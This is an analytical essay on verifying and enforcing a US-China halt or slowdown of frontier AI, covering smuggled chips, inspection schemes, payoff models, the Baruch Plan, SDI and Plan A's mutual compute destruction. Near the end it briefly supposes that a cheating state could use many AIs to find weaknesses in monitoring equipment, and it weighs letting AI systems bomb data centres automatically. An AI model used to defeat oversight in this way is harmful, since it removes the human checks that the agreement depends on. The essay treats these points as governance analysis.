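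The argument about compute is also weaker for a halt than for a slowdown like Plan A. Under Plan A, a secret project with 0.5% of the open projects' compute falls further behind because they keep advancing. If the open projects halt, even a slow secret project will eventually overtake them. If Alexander's figure is right, a halt of two or three years would be fairly safe from a project of this size, but a 20-year halt would need inspectors to find the missing chips.

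### Smuggled chips and good faith

China may already have more unrecorded chips than Plan A's secret project would use. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, was about a third of all the compute in the country. That would be only 0.3% of the world total of 200 million in Plan A's 2029, but the world total would be much smaller in 2027, so an agreement made then would face a larger hidden share.

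Smuggling on this scale leaves few complete records. In March 2026 American prosecutors announced the arrest of Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. They accused him of routing $2.5 billion of servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Fortune (2026) reported that he pleaded not guilty. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched six months of government records for diverted chips and thought its count was almost certainly too low.

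Kokotajlo points out that chip smuggling could ruin an agreement that both governments wanted. Washington would ask where the missing chips were, and Beijing might truthfully answer that it didn't know. Washington could not tell that answer from a lie and would suspect a secret project. He says it matters more for an agreement that China knows where its chips are than that the United States does.

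American chip controls add to this problem, because a Chinese company with banned chips has good reason to keep them out of any register that Americans might see. Kokotajlo would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them. If neither happened, Beijing could offer an amnesty to companies that declared their chips, but few would accept unless Washington also promised not to seize the chips or punish the owners. China could start a private register now, without agreeing to anything, so that it would have records to show if it later wanted a halt.

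### Inspections that reveal too much

A state may refuse inspectors even if it has nothing forbidden to hide, because inspections may show its rival how to attack or which of its forces are weak. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this danger is the main reason states so seldom limit their weapons. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection reveals enough about a state's arming to reassure its rival without making the state too vulnerable.

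Their model shows how much a state must see. In each period, a state that cheats has a chance λ of getting the weapon, and its rival has a chance τ of noticing an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The cheat pays a cost k for trying and gains G if it succeeds. S is the most that the agreement can offer it for complying, which it loses if it is caught or if it succeeds, because the new weapon will then be obvious. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, the agreement can hold without inspectors if

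[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

With a λ of 10%, a cost of 1, a reward of 30 and a gain of 100, the rival needs at least a 22% chance of noticing an attempt in each period, which spies and satellites might provide. If the gain is 300, the rival needs at least a 96% chance, which would almost certainly require inspectors. A government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance is in the second case, so AI may need unusually close inspection.

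Coe and Vaynman found the same difficulty in three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because Saddam Hussein's government thought the United States would use the findings to overthrow it. The inspections never convinced the world that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes, and that doubt contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept arms limits without inspections. The most successful interwar agreement covered only large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

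An inspector at an AI company might see its training methods, its customers' data or a way into its networks. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement could lead to leaks of sensitive information. Technology might reduce this risk by letting inspectors confirm a fact without seeing the evidence for it.

MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one such scheme. The data centre keeps its records and gives inspectors a hash of each one, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. Inspectors later choose some records at random. The operator puts these into a sealed facility with no outside connection, where computers repeat the work and report only whether the results match the records. Neither country has to trust the other's chips. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was correct and reveal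 nothing else, may eventually replace the sealed facility, but they are still far too slow for routine use.

A sealed facility would protect models better than ideas. If spies could leak 1,000 bits a second from it, they would need about 250 years to steal a trillion-byte model but only 80 seconds to steal a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method. Companies would have to keep their most valuable methods out of the sampled work or accept some risk of having them stolen.

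Each country might also suspect hidden flaws in the checking equipment. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest sending every output through two security processors, one from each bloc, and shutting the device down if the two disagree. A flaw planted by one side would then be of little use without the other's help. The second processor might raise the cost of the security equipment from 5% to 10% of the cost of the chip.

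Plan A would have companies publish their research, which would largely remove the risk of inspectors stealing secrets. The United States would lose its lead in methods, though not in chips. A secret project could also use everyone else's discoveries.

A halt should be easier to inspect than a slowdown because inspectors need to confirm only that nobody is training a large model, not how any model works. The limit on warships was similar in this respect. Political timing may matter too. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that states that have long expected deception sometimes accept intensive verification when a change of leader or social unrest makes a rival's intentions less certain. If so, a new president or a succession in Beijing could create an opportunity for an agreement, though it could also endanger an existing one.

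### Could a cheat still get away with it?

Better algorithms are the most serious threat to a long halt. A reader responding to the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A predicted that researchers would probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Limits on giant data centres would then achieve little. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, a secret project with 1/200th of the open projects' compute could match their starting abilities in about five years.

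Plan A includes measures to slow such discoveries. The reader wanted to go further by stopping researchers from sharing them and keeping Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories at all times. Another reader objected that both governments would then learn of any breakthrough and could each use it in secret. Kokotajlo worried that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Alexander accepts that such agreements become impossible once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI, and he sees this as a reason to finish the safety work within a few decades. The safe period could be much shorter under a research ban that nobody can fully enforce.

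Inspectors might also find a violation too late. If they had a 20% chance of discovering a secret project each month, they would have a 74% chance of finding it within six months and a 93% chance within a year. That would probably be soon enough if the project used a small hidden cluster and needed a decade to finish, but not if a company secretly used a giant declared data centre. Kokotajlo notes that a company could cheat as soon as a monthly auditor left, or pass off dangerous training as safety research. He proposes that research data centres continuously publish logs of their work, so that rival companies and foreign governments can examine them. A halt would leave less to argue about, because it would ban any large training run, whatever its purpose.

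Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, think China would sign an agreement intending to break it. They argue that China has consistently taken the benefits of trade agreements while using state power to avoid the obligations. In their view, American courts would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not have to. They compare this to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements. They add that because China is behind, it would gain by slowing everyone else while it sped up.

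Dodge and Hochberg also consider verification almost impossible. The same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack, and nothing that an inspector could count would differ between the two. This is a strong objection to an agreement about how states use AI, such as the November understanding on military decisions, but a much weaker objection to a halt. Dodge and Hochberg say that inspectors cannot limit chip-hours, but Scher and Thiergart propose to count them, and a large training run uses a great many in one place or over a network that inspectors can tap.

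China's record in trade is a good reason not to rely on its promises or its courts. It is a weaker guide to how China would treat foreign inspectors in its data centres, because trade agreements do not usually provide for similar inspections. The Soviet Union built its secret biological weapons programme under a convention that had no inspections. Before halting any of its own work, an American government that shared Dodge and Hochberg's suspicions could test China's intentions by asking for access to a few large data centres and offering the same access in return. The United States would lose little if China refused, though given Iraq's behaviour, a refusal would not prove that China meant to cheat.

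## What would a state that is behind want in return?

Even if inspectors could prove that American laboratories had stopped, Beijing might refuse to stop Chinese ones, because a halt would leave China behind for as long as it lasted. Salib (2026) predicts in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will reject any slowdown that puts it permanently in second place. Some Americans openly want to keep it there. Anthropic wrote in its May 2026 policy paper that the United States and its allies might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped Chinese companies from evading chip controls and distilling American models. A Chinese official who read this could reasonably see a halt as another way to lock in the lead.

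The Cold War record may not reassure Chinese officials either, because Washington's favourite example of shared restraint involves a rival that no longer exists. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) describes a conversation in Beijing in which an American said the superpowers had needed more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. A Chinese counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union", although arms control probably did little to cause the Soviet collapse.

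American leaders fear being overtaken. The Biden administration limited chip sales to China partly in the belief that the first country to reach AGI would dominate permanently, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In his slowdown essay, Amodei urged democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible", as NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* noted.

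If the United States halted, China would probably catch up in about a year. Limits on compute or research methods would probably erase only part of the American lead, according to ChinaTalk. Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so giving up a large share of its compute would set a laboratory back less than one might expect.

### The price of second place

The two states in the worked example were equals, and a joint halt was worth 60 to each. A follower may value a halt less, because its rival would keep the better models. Suppose that, at the middle level of danger, a joint halt is worth 30 to the follower. Racing while the leader halts is worth 40, so the follower will race even if it is certain the leader has stopped. Better inspections cannot solve this problem, because the follower isn't racing out of fear that the leader will cheat.

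Offering the follower benefits worth more than 10, on the condition that it halts, restores its reason to halt. If the benefits are worth b, the follower should halt only if it sees at least a 20 / (10 + b) chance that the leader will halt too. With benefits worth 11, it would have to be about 95% sure.

| Benefits to the follower | Value of a joint halt to it | How sure it must be that the leader will halt |
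|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | It races even if certain |
| 11 | 41 | 95% |
| 15 | 45 | 80% |
| 20 | 50 | 67% |
| 30 | 60 | 50% |

The leader has to give something up to provide these benefits. Suppose it loses as much as the follower gains, and a joint halt was worth 60 to it at first. It must then give up less than 20, or it too would prefer to race while its rival halts. Any bargain therefore has to fall between 10 and 20. At 15, each state gets 45 from the halt and has to be 80% sure that the other will halt. The best benefits to offer are therefore ones worth much more to the follower than what the leader gives up to provide them.

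What the follower would want in return also depends on how it rates its chances in a race. In the example, each state had an even chance of winning if both raced. A follower that puts its chance at 20% expects −28 from a race instead of −10, so with benefits of 15 it would need to be only 29% sure of the leader. A follower that puts its chance at 80% would need to be 88% sure.

### The Baruch Plan

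The United States made an offer to a state that was behind in June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. The offer grew out of a report published that March by a group under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. Robert Oppenheimer wrote much of the report. The group wanted an international authority to control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. The authority would spread these plants among several countries, so that if one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would still have some on theirs.

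President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no Security Council member could veto them. The authority would take over in stages, and the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its remaining secrets only once the controls were working. Truman told Baruch privately that America should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm.

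Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All countries would sign a ban on atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and arrangements for control would come later. Less than two weeks later, the United States exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

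To Moscow, the American stages looked like a way to keep the Soviet Union in second place. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits and factories to an authority in which America's friends had a majority, while the United States still had the bomb. Washington could have stopped at any stage and kept what it had learned. Even if Washington had completed every stage, Soviet engineers would have lacked the Americans' knowledge of how to build a bomb.

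A better offer might also have failed. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one four years later. He may have wanted his own bomb whatever Washington proposed. But Baruch's insistence on ending the veto, which Acheson thought unnecessary, made refusal easier.

An AI agreement could run into the same quarrel over who goes first. If Chinese laboratories had to stop and admit inspectors before Washington relaxed any chip controls, Beijing would be in Moscow's position. Smaller, matched steps would limit what either side could lose, but the United States would keep its advantage in knowledge even after halting its own work.

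### Does Beijing think it is losing?

The AI Futures Project expects China to want a deal. *Introducing Plan A* argues that China is losing and would therefore benefit from an enforced tie. Kokotajlo thinks the American advantage in compute will keep the United States ahead by default, and that China could not safely let America have superintelligence even six months before China did. He told 80,000 Hours that the United States is probably less likely than China to want an agreement, since a country in the lead tends to think things are going well.

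But he also thinks Chinese leaders probably believe time is on their side, with some reason. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan points out that China leads in batteries, solar panels, electricity generation, industrial robots and many other technologies. The critic doubts that a rising, confident power would accept one of the most invasive deals in history to prevent a downfall it does not expect. Even if an eight-month lead in AI would give America dominance, China might not recognise this in time.

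One of the plan's creators replied that China is much less likely to want a deal if it catches up, or if it fails to see that a gap of a few months could be fatal. The United States would then have more reason to want one. This is right, but an agreement needs both governments to want it at the same time. If the American lead is large and obvious, China wants a deal but the United States sees no need for one. If the lead disappears, their positions may be reversed. The best time for an agreement may be when neither government is confident of winning.

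Beijing may also measure success differently. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) found that Chinese policy focused more on economic and industrial uses of AI than on a race to AGI, and expected China to remain at least a close second. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly describes Chinese developers as competing in other ways, partly because of their constraints. China could therefore ask for less in return for a halt, because its factories and hospitals could keep adopting existing AI. But it may also feel no urgent need for a deal just because it is behind.

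China's requests suggest that it wants inputs it can build on. Before the September summit, according to Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*, Beijing wanted looser export controls and had separately sought relief from restrictions on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly. Yet when Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, Beijing told companies to pause their orders and buy Chinese chips instead. It seems to value independence from American suppliers more than a temporary supply of better chips.

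China Books Review's *Before parity* argues from nuclear history that credible talks on governing AI will have to wait until Beijing has comparable capabilities. The ABM Treaty supports this, since Moscow signed it only after catching up in missiles. The 1963 test ban is evidence against it, because the United States then had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. Equality seems to make agreement easier without being essential.

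Waiting for equality could also defeat the purpose of a halt. The gap widened in autumn 2026, so Chinese models might not catch up before someone builds superintelligence. If they did, the two countries would be in the kind of close race that tempts developers to drop precautions.

In the meantime, *Before parity* suggests a smaller bargain. When a new model crosses an agreed threshold, its developers would give others time to strengthen their defences, and Beijing would promise to do the same if a Chinese model ever surpassed America's. Washington would be giving up little by acknowledging that China could one day lead, and the acknowledgement may matter to Beijing.

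### What the leader could give and take back

A benefit the leader can withdraw gives the follower a reason to keep its promise, since it would lose the benefit by cheating. But it also leaves the follower dependent on the leader. In the example, a follower promised benefits of 15 should refuse to halt if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the leader will withdraw them afterwards, even if it is sure the leader will halt.

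| Offer | What the leader could take back | What the follower would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the leader's AI | The access, immediately | Whatever it had already made or repaired with the AI |
| A share of revenue | Future payments | Money already paid |
| Permission to catch up | The permission, until the follower draws level | Its own models and skills |
| A joint laboratory | Money, staff and any chips on the leader's soil | Its researchers' knowledge and copies of shared models |
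| Open research | Future publications | Everything already published |

*Before parity* proposes giving China limited access to Mythos in return for restraint. Anthropic's engineers would use the model to look for flaws in the software of an agreed set of important Chinese companies, with a cap on its use. The repairs would last even if the access ended. But the companies would have to show American engineers where their software was weak, and Beijing already suspects that American AI is a cyber weapon.

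The American and Chinese governments have been moving away from sharing models. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes an American system that uses export controls to decide who may have the newest models, and a similar Chinese system that is taking shape. China has not approved any American model for domestic use, and its authorities have told people to uninstall Anthropic's. A promise of access would be worth little to a government that did not want its companies to depend on the models.

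China has another reason to be cautious, because Washington has tightened and loosened its rules on chip sales several times since early 2025. The tightening in November 2026 was partly meant to calm public anger over Nvidia's sales to companies suspected of diverting chips to China, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. A follower could therefore keep every term of a halt and still lose the benefits because of a scandal in the leader's country.

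India had a similar experience with nuclear fuel. In 1963 the United States agreed to fuel India's Tarapur power station for 30 years. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Congress tightened the export law in 1978, and by the early 1980s India had to turn to France for fuel.

Money is simpler to share than technology. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies sign binding promises to give away part of their profits if those profits reached a significant share of the world economy. The proposal was meant to spread the benefits of AI broadly, but similar promises could be used to pay a rival to halt. American companies would keep earning money from existing models, and a share could go to China for each year that it complied.

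A neutral country could hold the money in advance, so that Washington could not cancel a payment during a political dispute. Revenue would still do little to reassure a government that mainly fears a military threat. It might also be the hardest benefit to defend in Congress, because members would be voting to send American profits to Beijing.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a research programme, later called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), to develop defences that could destroy nuclear missiles in flight. Soviet leaders feared that such a shield would make it safer for America to strike first. Within a week Reagan suggested that a future president could give the Soviet Union the same defence, to show that America did not want the shield for an attack.

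Reagan seems to have meant his offer. He repeated it to Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva in 1985, and in a letter in July 1986 he proposed a treaty that would combine sharing with the elimination of ballistic missiles. Walter Mondale, his opponent in the 1984 election, said in a debate that he sharply disagreed with sharing the country's most advanced technology with the Soviet Union. Many of Reagan's own officials also opposed sharing it.

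When the two leaders met again at Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev told Reagan that he could not take the offer to share SDI seriously. He said the United States would not share oil equipment, machine tools or even dairy equipment, and that sharing SDI would be a "second American revolution". Reagan answered that he would give up the programme if he thought its benefits would not be shared. They came close to agreeing to eliminate their countries' ballistic missiles, and perhaps all their nuclear weapons, within ten years. The talks failed because Gorbachev wanted SDI confined to the laboratory for that period and Reagan refused.

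Gorbachev had good reasons for doubt even if he thought Reagan sincere. Reagan would leave office in January 1989, long before there was a shield to share, and his successor might have opposed sharing it, as Mondale did. The American military would also have had a strong reason to hold back the best version, because a country that knew exactly how the defence worked could find ways around it. Nobody ever tested the promise, since the United States never built the shield Reagan had described.

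America's refusal to sell oil equipment was strong evidence that it would not share SDI, which would have been a much larger concession. An American president who offered to share superintelligence while banning the sale of advanced chips would give Beijing the same reason to doubt the offer. A government that wanted Beijing to believe its promises of future benefits could begin by delivering some now.

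### A joint laboratory

Gorbachev's doubt also applies to a proposal for sharing AI. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) notes that copying an AI model costs almost nothing, so a leader could let its rival catch up instantly by sharing its best one. This makes models an unusually cheap benefit to offer. But a country that had promised to share could secretly develop a better model and hand over an inferior one.

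They suggest that the two countries build AI together so that neither has to rely on the other's word. The joint laboratory would merge a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and both governments would direct their AI investments to it. It would recruit the best researchers with the highest pay and assemble the most compute in the world. Its researchers would make one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions. The two countries would also split the compute for running the models roughly equally, because the best model is of little use to a country that can run only a few copies of it.

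The scheme works only if the joint laboratory stays ahead of every other project. Beijing would have trouble confirming that lead while American companies kept their strongest models in-house. Either government could also use what its scientists learned at the joint laboratory to help a secret project at home.

If the chips were in the United States, Washington could lock the Chinese staff out overnight, so the laboratory would need sites in both countries or a neutral host. Washington could not take back what Chinese researchers had learned, which makes the offer more credible to Beijing and less attractive to Congress. An equal split of compute would also be a very large concession by the United States, which has far more of it.

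Goldstein and Salib propose the laboratory as an alternative to a halt, which they consider unrealistic for AI. Countries that give up advanced AI also lose the cures and wealth it might bring, whereas cutting nuclear weapons frees money for schools and hospitals. This objection is strongest against a permanent halt, since a temporary one would mainly delay those benefits.

A joint laboratory could also support a halt, although its proponents don't intend it for that purpose. If the two governments made it the only place where anyone could train frontier models, they could pause training together, and each would have people inside who would notice if it resumed. The laboratory would then resemble the international authority that Acheson and Lilienthal wanted for uranium.

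### Letting the follower catch up

Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would let dozens of companies around the world reach the frontier. They would publish research on how they designed and trained their models, but not the finished models, and conversations with customers would stay private. Kokotajlo calls this a serious concession to China and part of the reason Beijing might accept the plan. He is open to bargaining over how large a compute advantage the United States should keep in return.

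Publication is the hardest of these benefits to reverse. Washington could order companies to stop publishing, but Chinese laboratories would keep everything they had already read. Publication would therefore give China a reason to keep complying only if useful new research kept appearing. Much less would appear under a halt than under Plan A, so Washington might also have to offer something it could deliver in instalments.

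A halt could also let China catch up without anyone publishing anything. The two governments could set the limit at the level of the best American model and let Chinese companies continue until they reached it. A joint halt would then be worth about as much to China as to America. However, Washington would have to accept a Chinese equivalent of America's most dangerous cyber model. A company aiming for the limit might also overshoot it, since developers cannot predict exactly what a training run will produce.

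AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* would allow less. It recommends that the United States keep a fixed lead in compute rather than the largest possible one, and tie the quality of the chips it exports to the performance of China's own chips. Chinese companies would have more compute than they do now but would never close the gap. This would do more to ease American fears of being overtaken than Chinese fears of remaining permanently in second place.

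Terms that satisfy one government tend to alarm the other. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the features of Plan A most attractive to China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones most likely to make it unacceptable in Washington. A deal that kept a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. This corresponds to the case in the payoff example where the follower asks for more than 20 and the leader cannot give that much. The two governments may still reach a bargain if both fear a catastrophe enough, because greater danger makes racing alone worth less to each.

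### If the agreement collapses

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that Plan A would leave China much stronger if it and the United States went back to racing. Before the deal, the United States would have 80% of the world's compute and China 8%, a ratio of ten to one. By 2040 they would have 35% and 20%, less than two to one. Chinese companies would also have caught up in methods, because all research would be public. Forethought thinks China could plausibly win a renewed race because of its strength in manufacturing, and fears that a Chinese victory would put the whole world under a single dictator.

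Plan A would have each side destroy the other's new compute if the deal fails, which would return the compute ratio to about ten to one. But Forethought doubts that governments would go through with it. Even if they did, China would keep the published methods and probably better chip technology.

Kokotajlo answers a similar worry by saying that the United States would keep its compute lead, but this is only partly reassuring when that lead shrinks so much. He also says negotiators could change the terms, for example by reserving a larger share of compute for the United States. None of the commenters on Forethought's essay rebutted the point about China. One praised it and asked whether anyone was studying how to design a deal that preserved the present balance of power.

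Forethought does not think the objection defeats Plan A, because it judges that the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of Chinese dominance. People who think a takeover is unlikely would weigh these risks differently, and they probably include many of the American officials who would have to approve a deal.

The starting shares are also uncertain. In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China had 15%, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. That five-to-one ratio is half the one Plan A starts from, although the two ratios may not measure the same things. If China's share is larger than the plan assumes, China has less catching up to do and less reason to make concessions for the chance to catch up.

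A halt of two or three years would shift the balance less than a slowdown lasting until 2040, particularly if America and China also limited chip production. But that limit would preserve America's present advantage, so China would probably want more in return, such as published methods or permission to reach the American level before stopping.

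## Do threats make a rival more likely to halt?

If a leader cannot offer a rival enough to make a halt attractive, it can try to make refusal more painful. Sanctions might bring the rival to negotiations. Once the two have an agreement, a threat to disable the rival's chips might deter it from cheating. Without an agreement, sabotage or military force might stop the rival's project.

Each of these threats has to come with a promise not to carry it out if the follower halts. In the earlier example, a follower gets 30 from a joint halt and 40 from racing while the leader halts, so it races. A 15-point sanction on racing would lower its value to 25, making halting the better choice if halting spares the follower the sanction. But if the follower sees an even chance that the leader will impose the sanction anyway, halting is worth only 22.5, and it will race.

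More generally, if a sanction would do harm t, and s is the chance that the rival suffers it even after complying, the threat adds only t × (1 − s) to the case for halting. When s is 1, even the threat of a ruinous sanction has no effect. The strategist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1966 that "one more step and I shoot" deters a man only if he believes he won't be shot if he stops.

### Threatening trade

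Salib and Simon Goldstein expect China to reject permanent second place, so in October 2026 they argued that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade unless China joins a mutual slowdown deal.

China has a lot of trade to lose. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia, argues that China depends more on the world economy than the United States depends on China's, and that Xi needs foreign trade and investment to keep China's economy growing. Washington can use this dependence only as far as other countries join in restricting trade. McFaul opposes cutting most economic ties, partly because a China that no longer needed American trade would have less to lose from a war. Cutting those ties would also weaken Washington's position in bargaining over AI, because it could no longer threaten to cut them.

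American tariff threats have lost some of their force. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the president's emergency tariffs, and a 34% duty on Chinese goods fell to a temporary 10%. The Atlantic Council's *As the Trump-Xi summit draws closer, trade uncertainty still looms large* estimated that the average tariff on Chinese goods was still about 24%. Extending older tariffs from roughly 60% of Chinese imports to 80% would raise the average to only 28%. Doubling those tariffs would restore the earlier level, but China would almost certainly retaliate.

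In October 2025 China answered American trade measures with a threat of its own, restricting exports of rare earths, minerals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. The two presidents agreed on a freeze at the end of the month. According to TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025), Washington suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, and Beijing paused its rare earth limits. The two threats cancelled each other out, and neither country changed course on AI.

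In Trivium China's *Nobody Knows Where the Line Is, and That's the Problem*, Evan Medeiros, who worked on China policy under President Obama, says China tends to restrict goods that matter to American national security instead of hitting the whole American economy. It also increasingly punishes American companies for obeying American laws. Neither government knows how much pressure the other will tolerate. Threats can also become less credible. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* warned that this was happening to American tariffs because Washington kept pausing them for 90 days at a time.

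Trade pressure can probably bring China to talks, but whether it could bring about a halt depends on how much Beijing values AI. A government that sees AI as one important industry among many might give up stronger models to protect its exports, but one that expects superintelligence to determine which country dominates the world would accept a recession to get it. Chinese policy in 2026 is closer to the first view, so a trade threat would probably work better now than after Beijing had adopted American laboratories' expectations about AI. Washington could therefore weaken its own threat by convincing Beijing of how powerful AI will be.

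### Have chip controls given Washington leverage?

The United States already puts pressure on Chinese AI by limiting chip sales. Some Americans would ease these limits in exchange for Chinese restraint. Friedman, for example, includes conditional relief among the modest measures he thinks could be worthwhile. Chinese officials have repeatedly brought up the limits, so they evidently value relief.

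But Washington did not design the controls as a bargaining tool. The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) describes the aim of Biden's technology policy as staying several generations ahead, especially in chips and AI. The controls came with no demand that China stop or slow its AI development, so China could not end the pressure by complying, which means s, as used above, was close to 1. Many in Beijing took the controls as proof of hostile intent, and Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that they have probably made cooperation less likely.

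The controls have hurt Chinese developers. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, which argues for a complete ban on sales, describes Chinese production of AI chips as severely constrained and at least a generation behind. It also cites $16 billion in Chinese orders for American chips. After Trump decided in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million, according to AI Frontiers.

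Beijing discouraged those orders in favour of Chinese chips. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) even says that China did not want the chips, although the size of the orders suggests that its companies did. The controls do not seem to have made a halt more attractive to Beijing, and they may not even achieve the narrower goal of slowing Chinese AI. Steinfeld (2025), who accepts that goal for the sake of argument, concludes that in many ways the controls fail to meet their objectives or risk failing.

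Washington has also given up some of this leverage without asking for any restraint in AI in return. Rush Doshi, a former White House official, called the decision to export such chips "possibly decisive in the AI race", Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported. If he was right, access to those chips was one of the best bargaining assets the United States had. American companies have a strong interest in such sales. Chinese orders made up more than 20% of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022, according to Lawfare, while Nvidia reports no direct government contracts. A president who promised to keep the controls until China halted would have to resist pressure from these companies for as long as the negotiations lasted.

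### Disabling each other's chips

An agreement also needs a way to punish cheating. Plan A, the slowdown proposed by Kokotajlo's group, relies on "mutually assured compute destruction". Companies would keep building data centres under the plan, so if the agreement broke down, the resulting race would be much faster. Forethought calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much compute after three years and 10,000 times as much by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, an explosion that would have taken a year at the start would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

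To prevent this, each country would design its new chips to run only while receiving coded messages from its rival. In case someone found a way around the codes, each country would also build its new data centres abroad, within its rival's reach. Kokotajlo suggests Mongolia for the American ones and Canada for the Chinese ones.

Suppose China then caught an American company starting an intelligence explosion, and Washington refused to stop it. China would stop sending the messages and move to seize the data centres in Mongolia, where the staff would probably destroy the chips to keep China from using them. The United States would presumably do the same to the Chinese data centres in Canada. Both countries would then have roughly the compute they had before the agreement.

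Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that destruction should be expensive enough that no government would use it in a tariff dispute, and that it should kill few people, because missile strikes on data centres in Virginia could start a world war. Governments would handle smaller disputes with ordinary diplomatic pressure. One critic of the AI Futures Project's plan complains that it describes the stalemate in detail but includes almost nothing about how the two countries would make decisions together.

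Forethought doubts that the threat would work. If an inspector took several days to notice a violation, the intelligence explosion could already be over. Even if the explosion was only half finished, the violator could copy its models and methods elsewhere before losing its chips. It could also use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment.

Carrying out the threat might also take too long, because a country that cheated could secretly disable the shutdown codes and then fly in troops to defend its data centres. Keeping each country's forces well away from its own sites would reduce this danger. A third power would complicate matters further. If some European data centres were within American reach and others within Chinese reach, neither country could stop Europe by itself.

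Forethought worries most that the injured country would choose not to respond to a violation. Fear of retaliation, which restrains the attacker in nuclear deterrence, would here protect the cheat, because a country that destroys its rival's data centres can expect to lose its own. Suppose enforcement would do a country 40 units of harm, and ignoring the violation risks a catastrophe that would do it 100. The country should act only if it thinks the catastrophe is more than 40% likely. A cheat could therefore avoid enforcement by convincing other countries that the risk was only 30%.

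Enforcement would also do more economic harm as countries came to depend on AI. Forethought thinks countries would have to destroy chip factories and robots too, or the cheating country could quickly rebuild. China would have another reason to hesitate, because it would return to its old disadvantage in compute.

Kokotajlo accepts that a future American president, encouraged by progress in safety research, might call the other countries' bluff. He replies that those countries would let this happen only if they thought the danger was fairly small, and that this outcome would still be better than the present race. But his reply assumes governments can judge the danger correctly, and he says his greatest worry about the plan is that regulators will approve something unsafe.

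Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more credible, but a single error could wreck much of the world economy. Automatic bombing would also contradict the understanding Bessent announced in November 2026 that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

Friedman fears that countries would act too quickly in a crisis. Nuclear submarines can survive a surprise attack, so their owners can afford to wait. Exposed data centres could not, so each side would have a reason to seize or destroy the other's first, perhaps after a false alarm. His objection applies most strongly to the physical sites. A country that cut off the codes first would gain little as long as its rival could do the same in return, but one that had secretly made its own chips work without the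 codes could gain a great deal by striking first. Such a crisis is a real possibility. Friedman notes that the plan's own analysis estimates a chance of about 48% that the agreement will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

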